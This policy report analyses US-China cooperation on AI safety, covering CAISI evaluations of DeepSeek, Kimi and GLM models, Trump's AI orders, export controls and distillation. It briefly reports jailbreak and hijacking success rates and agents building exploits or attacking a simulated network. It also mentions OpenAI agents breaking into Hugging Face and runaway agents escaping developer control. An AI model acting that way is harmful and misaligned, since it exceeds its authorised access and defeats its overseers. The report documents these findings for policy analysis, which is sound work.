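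- With a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The center's staff were more careful. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*, they wrote that the results were preliminary, their measurements had "methodological limitations", and they were not endorsing any model.

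In a personal essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford objected to the center's entire evaluation, pointing out that the center had presented no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. That is a fair reply to Lutnick, but it doesn't address the jailbreak and hijacking results, because a model that attackers can turn against its user is unsafe even if its developer meant no harm.

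Later reports were narrower. In December 2025 CAISI, as the center was then called, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It also found that the model's political censorship depended on the language. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

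CAISI (2026) estimated on 1 May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It combined results from several benchmarks using a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and is even when the two are equal. V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

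DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of only about two months. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their AI newsletter, argued that three of the center's nine benchmarks explained the large difference in scores. One was private, the center scored another differently from the public leaderboard, and it ran V4 on only some of the third's tasks and estimated the rest. They also complained that the center tested coding with a simple set-up instead of the software that developers train their models to use. They noted that an index from the research group Epoch AI put the gap at three to seven months.

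These criticisms weaken the eight-month estimate but not the finding that V4 was behind. Epoch's index measured a slightly different gap, between models with published weights and closed ones, and the upper end of its estimate is close to the center's. The center also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It used private tests because a developer could not have trained on them, but this also means DeepSeek cannot check them. Brand and Lambert disagree with each other about how far behind the open models are.

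The V4 report also gives some reason to trust the center. It showed that V4 was cheaper to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result Lutnick would not have wanted.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is even more even-handed. The staff reported Z.ai's claims alongside their own results and used the prompt Z.ai recommended for mathematics, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks they tried worked on the model. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build working exploits when acting as an agent. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. The assessment has no section on Communist Party narratives.

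Six days after NIST released that assessment, the center and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Both institutes warned that the network had no active defenders and that their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 was based on a single benchmark.

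The Kimi K3 report also came out during the halt on public assessments. That makes two exceptions within a week, both for Chinese models, so it is more likely that officials were mainly worried about publishing results on American models.

### Can an examiner also be a partner?

A country can test another country's models and still cooperate with it. UK AISI has also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for cyber capabilities. Much of what the US center found would also help Chinese users and regulators, since Chinese companies have as much reason as American ones to avoid agents that give away company passwords.

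Engagement through the center is difficult because of what its political superiors want from the tests. Its mandate covers "malign foreign influence" as well as technical flaws, and a Chinese institute could hardly join a study of how often a model repeats the party's positions. For this reason, the Asia Society calls the center politically awkward as a formal counterpart, though indispensable for serious talks on testing. Beijing had complained about related measures even before the DeepSeek evaluation. In March 2025, after reports that Commerce Department bureaus had banned DeepSeek from government devices, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman objected to "politicizing trade and technological issues" (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*).

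The center's supporters in Congress may make partnership with China harder. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in June 2026 to let the center keep publishing, arguing in part that its research helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". If the center owes some of its support to such work, its director would take a risk by meeting with the developers of those platforms.

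The United States also needs cooperation less than China does. The center's staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on their own servers without asking Z.ai. Chinese testers cannot do this with the strongest American models because the developers keep the weights private. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, but American officials can easily interpret this as a request for sensitive technology. Exchanging test methods would avoid this problem because neither side would have to hand over a model, but the Chinese side still could not try the methods on the models that worry it most.

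### The network of institutes

The center and a Chinese counterpart might find it easier to meet in a larger group. The international network of AI safety institutes was the natural place to do so, but it formed without China, before CnAISDA existed.

The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the American center did, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI, it met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on good practice in testing. It has also published a list of practices and open questions, which NIST announced. Chinese testers can read the list, but they would learn more by running the same test alongside members and finding out why the results differed.

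In a network of institutes, the US center's weakness matters less because better-funded members, such as Britain's institute, can continue the work. Chinese experts could eventually learn a lot about testing from the British, but they would not learn how the US government judges a model or what result would alarm it.

### The Treasury's talks

The strongest evidence against the counterpart argument is that Bessent opened the 2026 talks for the Treasury while the center had no permanent director. Leaders have also reached at least one understanding without testers. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. It also reports that neither government put this in a written statement.

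But in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which his department cannot do alone. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported the remark in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The center's reports show why this work needs specialists. Its scores on one widely used coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the supporting software and how much text the model is allowed to produce. DeepSeek's and the center's estimates of how far V4 was behind differed by about six months. If American and Chinese officials each announced that a model was safe, a minister could not tell whether they had measured the same thing.

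Bessent could find testers outside the center for some subjects. Energy Department staff can test for nuclear and radiological risks, and NSA staff can test for cyberattacks, though both do much of this work in secret. For an open discussion with China, he would probably have to borrow people from the center.

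## Does Washington's emphasis on AI opportunity leave room for safety talks?

Bessent can borrow testers from the center, but the president decides what they may discuss with China. Since his first week back in office, Donald Trump has said his aim for AI is American dominance. Singer and colleagues listed his administration's emphasis on opportunity as one of three obstacles to engagement.

Washington's emphasis on AI opportunity could hinder safety talks in several ways. Officials who see AI as a race may believe that any restraint would give China the lead. Washington may have little to offer in exchange for Chinese commitments if it demands little of its own companies. Or safety may be such a low priority that nobody prepares proposals or asks for a meeting. These problems can occur separately. For example, an official who refuses to slow American companies might still welcome a warning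 about a Chinese accident.

### The policy of 2025

Trump repealed President Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. It was one of 78 Biden-era orders and other actions that he revoked in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It was 59th on the list, between an order that ended COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, not AI.

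Biden's order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opened by saying that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security among the possible harms. Biden also required AI companies to submit their safety tests to the government, a requirement that Trump called overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive.

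Three days after repealing Biden's order, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. It also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of that policy. The new order uses the word "safe" only when it cites the title of Biden's order.

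Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to other governments on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He wanted American technology to remain the world's standard and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Most of his complaints were about Europe, especially the European Union's rules on online content and personal data.

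Vance also warned against partnering with authoritarian regimes, which he said "never pays off in the long-term". He did not name China, but his examples were subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He was advising governments tempted by cheap Chinese technology. His warning does not by itself rule out talks with Beijing about accidents, but it would have given little encouragement to an American official who wanted them.

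The same day, the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, but China signed it. DW (2025) reported that the text called for AI that was "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities. The Americans reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, so the split does not by itself show that Beijing had accepted safety and Washington had rejected it. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the declaration did too little about national security.

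The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, also opposed the declaration, urging countries not to sign because the text was so vague. The French hosts had already moved the summit's focus from safety to adoption and investment. The American refusal to sign and China's signature are therefore both weak evidence of how willing each government is to discuss catastrophic risks.

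The Trump administration's AI action plan, published in July 2025, is subtitled "Winning the Race". Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that this wording reflects a real change in thinking. He says the Biden administration saw a race that the United States could lead but might never win. Competitors in a race with no visible end have reason to address the dangers they share. The Trump administration, in his account, believes that someone will win, so it values other goals mainly for their effect on the result.

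Werbach adds that the two administrations had more in common than their rhetoric suggests. Biden's officials had also tried to slow China's development of frontier AI.

### Growth, the lead and protection

The administration defends its emphasis on AI opportunity by arguing that regulation slows growth and erodes the American lead. Vance cited European privacy law, which he said had burdened smaller firms with endless legal costs and led some companies to block European users. He also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda with Paris AI* welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should not need approval to try something new.

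The suspicion about large companies is reasonable, since fixed compliance costs burden small firms more. But officials can limit rules to systems above a high capability threshold, where few small firms operate. The claim about the lead is harder to judge. Vance called the United States the leader in AI three weeks after the repeal, so American companies had kept their lead through almost fifteen months of Biden's order. A supporter of the repeal could answer that the order was short-lived and imposed only light duties, and that heavier ones would have followed.

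The administration also argues that American leadership in AI is itself a protection. Vance promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and that the administration would stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Jay Clayton said much the same when he took over the Super Intelligence Force.

This argument has some merit, because the country with the most advanced models usually learns of a dangerous capability first. It can use its lead to find and repair weaknesses in hospitals, banks and power grids before anyone else has a comparable model. But even the eight-month lead over DeepSeek that the center estimates is short for this purpose, since operators can take years to replace old equipment.

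A lead over China also does not protect against accidents with American AI. A larger lead would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and it might have made such an accident more likely if OpenAI had gained it by testing less. Vance's argument is strongest when the threat is a deliberate attack with a foreign model, which is only part of what AI safety talks cover.

### What moved in 2026

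The White House's view of the risks changed with the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model, according to CIO Dive. Officials began to plan a government role in testing advanced models, and industry resisted. An early draft of the resulting executive order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought too long. The final version, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May.

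CIO Dive called the order a "striking about-face", and Democrats in Congress pointed out that Trump's team had earlier rejected some of its central ideas. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that some tasks in the new order resembled those in the Biden order Trump had repealed. Both presidents wanted the government to learn about dangerous capabilities from the companies that develop them.

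Trump's order still differs from Biden's in two large ways. It only invites companies to take part, whereas Biden's required them to report, and its classified tests measure only models' cyber capabilities, although Biden's order covered many kinds of harm. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump repeated that the United States leads because it refuses "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and added a clause to stop anyone reading the testing provisions as authority for mandatory licences or permits.

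The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, saw several possible gaps in a voluntary scheme. A major developer could decline to take part, the government could define "covered frontier model" too narrowly to include a dangerous system, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger.

The administration has been willing to use compulsion, however. The Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, out of concern that adversaries could jailbreak it, according to the Asia Society. This measure was tougher than anything in the June order, and the administration imposed it while still describing itself as opposed to burdensome regulation. This suggests that Trump's officials will restrict an American model they consider a security threat.

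Trump's own statements changed less. Axios reported that in mid-September 2026 he rejected calls for guardrails on AI and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not enforced by law.

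In November Trump said that he did not mind guardrails but feared falling behind China. An agreement that bound both countries would answer that objection, whereas his September objection, that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs, left nothing to negotiate with Beijing. But he had not acted on the November remark, and it would be unwise to treat one sentence as a change of policy.

### Restraint and the lead

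The fear of falling behind is a stronger objection to restraint by one country than to restraint by both. Suppose American models are eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies waited three extra months before every release, the lead in released models would shrink to five months. If Chinese companies also waited three extra months, the lead would stay at eight.

The two governments find it hard to trust each other to limit AI development, because each would gain most if only the other side held back, and neither can easily check what the other's laboratories are doing. A US president who thinks China will cheat will therefore treat a mutual limit much like one that binds only the United States. A president who expects the US lead to grow has a further reason to refuse, because even a pause that both sides honored would delay the victory he expects.

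Vance said in Paris that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The Asia Society found that many American policymakers view any regulatory constraint in terms of competition with China, and that some actors may see even a voluntary review as the start of a licensing system. It is less clear how often concern about competition with China decides policy. The objection to the 90-day review was that it was too long, and companies would probably have said so even without a Chinese rival.

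The fear of losing ground also applies to only some kinds of engagement. Meeting to exchange views or calling about an accident doesn't delay any models. The two governments announced their dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails at home, so his emphasis on winning evidently did not stop him from agreeing to talk. That emphasis is a much more serious obstacle to limits on what companies may build or release, because such limits would necessarily delay someone.

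The AI race has made Washington more open to China in one respect. Werbach points out that an administration that wants the world to run on American technology has a reason to sell it widely, even to Chinese users. He quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who described the aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware all over the world". A token is a piece of text that a model processes, so Krishnan was measuring success by use. More trade would give American and Chinese officials more occasions to meet, but it would not give them a common view of safety. Other officials in Washington want to restrict chip sales to China further.

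### What Washington can promise

An agreement is also hard to reach if one government cannot carry out its side. Suppose the two countries agreed to test every frontier model for dangerous cyber capabilities before release. Beijing could add the test to the registration it already requires of companies offering generative AI services. Trump could ask American companies to comply, and most of the large ones might. But if one refused, the June order would give him no authority to hold back its model, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason to raise this problem.

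The September accord helps a little because an external auditor could confirm that a company had done what it promised. But a company could withdraw without breaking any law, and companies that never signed have made no such promises. Beijing would be relying on the goodwill of a few American executives as well as on the president's.

The restrictions on Anthropic, however, show that the government can force a company to act within days, though it has no settled rule for when it will do so. Export-control law is also an odd tool for keeping a promise to China, since its purpose is to keep technology away from foreigners. According to the Asia Society, the ban on foreign use of Fable 5 may have encouraged other countries to consider Chinese open models, which Washington cannot switch off.

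A national disclosure rule would give American negotiators firmer information about American models. In a December 2025 order, the White House (2025) told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws, so it could leave the public with less information than the strictest states require. Even under a weak standard, the federal government might learn things about American models that it could not otherwise be sure of learning.

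China has less to offer in safety talks than its many AI regulations suggest. Werbach is right that it has moved faster than the United States to regulate chatbots and other AI services. But its safety assessments mainly concern political content, and its companies' commitments on extreme risks are voluntary, like those of American companies. Each government would probably have to ask its companies for new commitments before it could make one to the other government.

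Werbach even sees the shortage of settled rules as an opening. He suggests that the two countries could work on cross-border methods of assessing AI systems, a largely technical task, and compare new forms of regulation. Several American conservatives have proposed such forms. Senator Josh Hawley wants to make AI providers liable for harm, and Dean Ball, the lead author of the action plan, has argued for a system of private governance. Werbach helped organise a workshop at Peking University in May 2025 and found great interest in such ideas among scholars from both countries. However, scholars have more freedom to explore than officials do, and a shared interest in new rules does not mean that either country would commit to following them.

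The lack of domestic rules matters least when the two governments are exchanging knowledge, because American officials can describe a test method or a type of failure without the power to license models. But they need to know what has gone wrong inside American companies, and under a voluntary system they may learn of an incident late or from the press.

### Safety under another name

If safety means everything in Biden's order, the emphasis on opportunity has clearly pushed it off the agenda. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety to AI security, by which it means protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks. The American institute's renaming was part of that shift. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, as CSIS notes, but it has continued to test frontier models.

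Much of the work Washington dropped was never likely to be a subject for talks with Beijing. Trump's officials object most to government work on bias, misinformation and inclusion, and American and Chinese negotiators would have had little chance of agreeing about misinformation under any president. According to Werbach, the safety institutes and NIST have narrowed their work to cybersecurity and alignment (whether AI systems do what their developers intend). He says officials recognise that failures in these areas could cause catastrophes and undermine national security. He also thinks the two countries have their clearest common interest here, and compares it to the interest Washington and Moscow shared in avoiding accidental nuclear escalation during the Cold War.

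Security may therefore be a better basis for talks than safety was, at least in American politics. A Republican senator who would dismiss a conference on AI ethics can support talks about keeping models away from terrorists. Washington's most influential agencies also take part when the subject is security. The Asia Society thinks the June order begins to treat the most capable models as strategically significant technologies, which could eventually help discussions with China about reducing risk. Chinese officials would not need a new term for the subject, because *anquan* means both safety and security.

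But the order starts with cyberattacks, a difficult subject to begin with because the United States and China each accuse the other of attacking their networks. The benchmark is also secret, because its thresholds could reveal what American agencies can do in cyberspace and what they defend against. An American delegation could tell its Chinese counterparts that the benchmark exists, but it could hardly explain how it works or what score would cause alarm.

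A more general problem, according to Werbach, is that many dangerous uses of frontier AI also have military or intelligence value, and neither government is likely to give up its own ability to use them. Security talks could then turn into each side complaining about the other's actions, as happened in Geneva in 2024. They could also deepen suspicion. The Asia Society warns that close cooperation between Washington and its AI companies can reinforce Beijing's belief that those companies are becoming part of the American security state. A Chinese official who believes that will doubt any assurance that an American model escaped by accident.

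The June order's cyber focus also leaves out much of what worries safety researchers, including biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. The Asia Society argues that a process built for cyber defence may miss these risks. It also fears that the two sides will talk past each other if the Americans discuss cyber defence while the Chinese ask for access to models.

American security policy goes somewhat beyond the June order, though. On 5 June Trump issued a national-security memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, requires defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Generals do not want weapons software that ignores its operators, and Chinese generals presumably agree. The memorandum concerns the government's own systems, so it does little about commercial models. But it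 shows that officials can discuss loss of control as a security problem without using the word "safety".

The October guidance on escaped AI agents is a more promising subject for talks because it is unclassified and deals with accidents inside AI companies. American and Chinese officials could compare views on how a company should contain a runaway agent and when it should tell its government, without revealing what the NSA's secret benchmark measures.

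## How does American suspicion of China limit cooperation?

American officials would need Chinese experts with whom to discuss runaway agents, but Washington treats some of the best-qualified ones as security risks. Singer and colleagues saw "minimal U.S. appetite for engagement with CnAISDA", in part because policymakers feared that technical cooperation would improve China's dual-use capabilities and members of Congress wanted to restrict AI research with China. They also cited the Commerce Department's decision to put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List.

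The bills have made little progress since June 2025. The listing has legal force, but it forbids less than many people assume, and some American institutions have been more cautious than the law requires.

### What an Entity Listing forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, first published the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about foreign buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. It now also lists organisations for broader national security and foreign policy reasons, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025).

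The US Bureau of Industry and Security added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List on 25 March 2025. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) states that the Academy had acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes", but it gives no examples. In *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), a report in the state-run China Daily, the Academy called the decision unjustified and said that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety. Both accounts could be true, since an army can use published research and one laboratory can work on both safety and weapons.

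American companies now need a licence to send the Academy anything that US export rules cover, including some goods made abroad, and officials refuse these licences by default. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add an organisation to the list by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one. The Pentagon could therefore keep the Academy on the list even if Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent decided that its scientists would be useful in his talks with China.

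But the listing restricts exports, not contact. The table applies the bureau's guidance to the kinds of contact safety researchers might want. It also draws on a Commerce Department brochure posted on Cal State East Bay's website.

| Contact with the Academy | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Exchanging views at a meeting | Allowed, though the bureau advises caution in all dealings |
| Discussing published papers, or speaking at a conference open to the interested public | Generally outside the rules |
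| Joint research that everyone involved is free to publish | Results are outside the rules, but data used in the project may not be |
| Downloading a model that the Academy has published | The bureau has no authority over imports |
| Sharing controlled source code or technical knowledge, even with an Academy employee visiting the United States | May need a licence |
| Sending chips or other American equipment to the Academy | Needs a licence, which the bureau presumes it will refuse |

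The limit on sharing unpublished knowledge probably matters most for safety work. Testers keep some of their best tests private, as the US center did when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. But research stops counting as fundamental, and loses its exemption, once the researchers restrict publication of their methods. An American tester can explain a published benchmark to the Academy's staff, but she might need a licence to share a private one, and the bureau would probably refuse it.

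The Academy's listing does not by itself cover the rest of CnAISDA, because the bureau does not automatically extend a listing to legally separate organisations. Other governments can still work with the Academy as long as they don't pass on controlled American goods or technology. Singer and colleagues note that Singapore has done red-teaming with the Academy, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

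In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration added another Chinese organisation with a record on safety, Zhipu (now Z.ai), to the same list (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The previous May, Zhipu had been the only Chinese developer to sign international safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Signing them did not exempt the company from export controls, though American officials could fairly say the commitments were never meant to do that. The US center still tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026.

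### Caution beyond the law

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, announced they would refuse papers from any institution under US sanctions. They said their California-based foundation had to comply with US law. The sanctions database they pointed to listed dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

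The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation for technology professionals, stopped taking funding applications from members who wanted to attend NeurIPS. Baptista reported for Reuters that the organisers then reversed the policy, apologised and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. NeurIPS's corrected *Institutional Eligibility* rule excludes only people and organisations on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, and anyone who represents or is affiliated with them. Americans may not provide services, including peer review, to anyone on that list, but the Entity List imposes no such ban.

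The organisers corrected the mistake after four days, but some Chinese scientists still turned down invitations to help oversee peer review, according to The Wire China. The organisers seem to have been afraid of breaking a complicated set of rules. Nothing suggests that they were hostile to China, but the effect on Chinese researchers was the same as if they had been.

American universities have felt more direct pressure. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, audited 30 of them for ties to institutions on its list of foreign research bodies of concern. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to the department's announcement, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. Some universities ended ties with organisations not on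 the list, as a precaution. The department publicly praised seven universities for going "above and beyond".

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, said that institutions that fell short of the department's standards were "on notice". The department gave no figure for how many of the severed ties involved AI or AI safety. It has a legitimate interest in these ties because it pays for research at the universities. But university administrators have more reason to end a harmless partnership with a Chinese laboratory than to keep it, because ending it may earn praise from the Pentagon and the university could lose its funding if they keep it.

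The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which are barred from defence contracts. In June 2026 it added 65 names, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). Alibaba is one of the 17 companies that signed China's own AI safety commitments in 2024. The biotechnology company WuXi AppTec, another of the 65, sued, and in August a federal court ordered the department to take it off the list for now. The ruling was preliminary and covered only one company, but it is a reason not to treat being listed as proof of military ties.

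### Two bills against joint research

The most sweeping proposal in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model. It would forbid Americans to conduct AI research "in collaboration with an entity of concern", a term that covers the Chinese government and every Chinese university, research laboratory and company. It would also forbid Americans to send AI research information directly to China or receive it from there.

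*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from Senator Hawley's office, defends his bill as a way to cut China off from "American ingenuity". The bill's list of banned acts has no exception for safety research or for work that is already public, so an American who emailed a published safety test to a colleague at Tsinghua could be breaking the law. A company or university that broke the law could be fined up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Both would lose federal grants and contracts. Hawley also proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology, which might have stopped the US center from downloading the models it tests.

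Hawley's bill found no co-sponsors. By July 2026 the Senate had only referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025).

The SAFE Research Act came closer to becoming law, passing the House of Representatives on 10 September 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that it would have denied federal grants to researchers with broadly defined "affiliations" to "hostile foreign entities". BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) gives an example of the collaboration at stake, a study in which the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities analysed 8,575 tumours to find new targets for treatment.

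University groups and the American Physical Society opposed the bill, and two of the university associations complained that Congress had not properly debated it. The Senate left it out of its version of the act, and the Association of American Universities confirmed that negotiators dropped it from the final version.

Even a failed bill of this kind can discourage research. The SAFE Research Act would have denied scientists federal money for at least five years after they ended a forbidden tie, according to COSSA's *ICYMI*, a bulletin from a group of social science associations. A young researcher who starts a lawful project with a Chinese laboratory today has to consider that a later Congress might revive the rule and count the project against her.

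A revival now looks less likely. House Republicans passed the defence bill that contained it on a party-line vote, and Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, but the poll does not show whether they want their government to discuss AI with China.

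### Chips and rented computing

Chip controls limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to train and run models. In 2026 the administration loosened these controls before tightening them. In January, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and began judging applications case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register allow a seller to ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that banned organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

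Chinese companies ordered few H200s. In an interview on 20 November, Bessent said this was because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip that China could buy with a licence.

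A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can still rent time on one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that selling computing time was not an export because nothing passed to the customer. It changed its position on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this is about the maximum capacity of 750 H100 or H200 chips.

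The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centers that already rent this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with different exceptions.

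These measures do little direct harm to safety cooperation. Testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training one, so a Chinese safety team could do a good deal of work with fewer than 750 chips. The indirect harm could be greater, because Beijing is less likely to trust a government that is trying to slow its AI industry.

The bureau announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department therefore wrote the new restrictions on China while he was leading the talks with China. The announcement's unusual wording suggests that the government was split over whether to issue the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips,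 though he played them down on 20 November.

The controls may become stricter still. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that allegations of Chinese espionage involving Nvidia's chief executive fuelled a bipartisan push for tougher chip controls in the year-end defence bill.

### Copied answers and closed accounts

Controls on chips do not stop distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. AI companies often use it to make a small, cheap model from their own larger one. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. The developers would need accounts with an American company to do this, and would have to send its models a great many questions, but they would not need American chips.

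Outsiders cannot easily judge how much Chinese models rely on distillation, because the American companies hold the account records. If the accusation is right, it weakens the case that chip controls can preserve a long lead. But a company that learns mainly from its competitor's answers will find it easier to follow than to overtake. Distillation may also be a safety problem, since the new model can pick up the older one's abilities without its safeguards. The US center's finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak is consistent with this, but DeepSeek may simply have put less work into safeguards.

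The accusation makes technical meetings awkward, because engineers at the accused companies are among the people who know most about how Chinese models behave. The two governments still announced their AI dialogue later the same month.

The US government had gone further in June, when it briefly barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The measure resembles the long-standing "deemed export" concept in export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. The ban applied to all foreigners, so it shut out British as well as Chinese nationals.

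The suspension shows what could happen to a joint project, although it was too brief to be good evidence of a settled policy. If American and Chinese researchers agreed to test an American model together, Washington could end the Chinese researchers' access within days, and they would know that before they started.

### The case against engagement

People who believe that advanced AI could kill a great many people may still oppose talks with China as a risk to safety, because they think the danger makes it essential for the United States to stay ahead. On this view, only a country with a comfortable lead can delay a dangerous model and still be first. If China does not keep its promises, an agreement would slow only the American side. And if Beijing wants better chips in exchange for talking, the United States would be giving away the lead that allows it to be careful.

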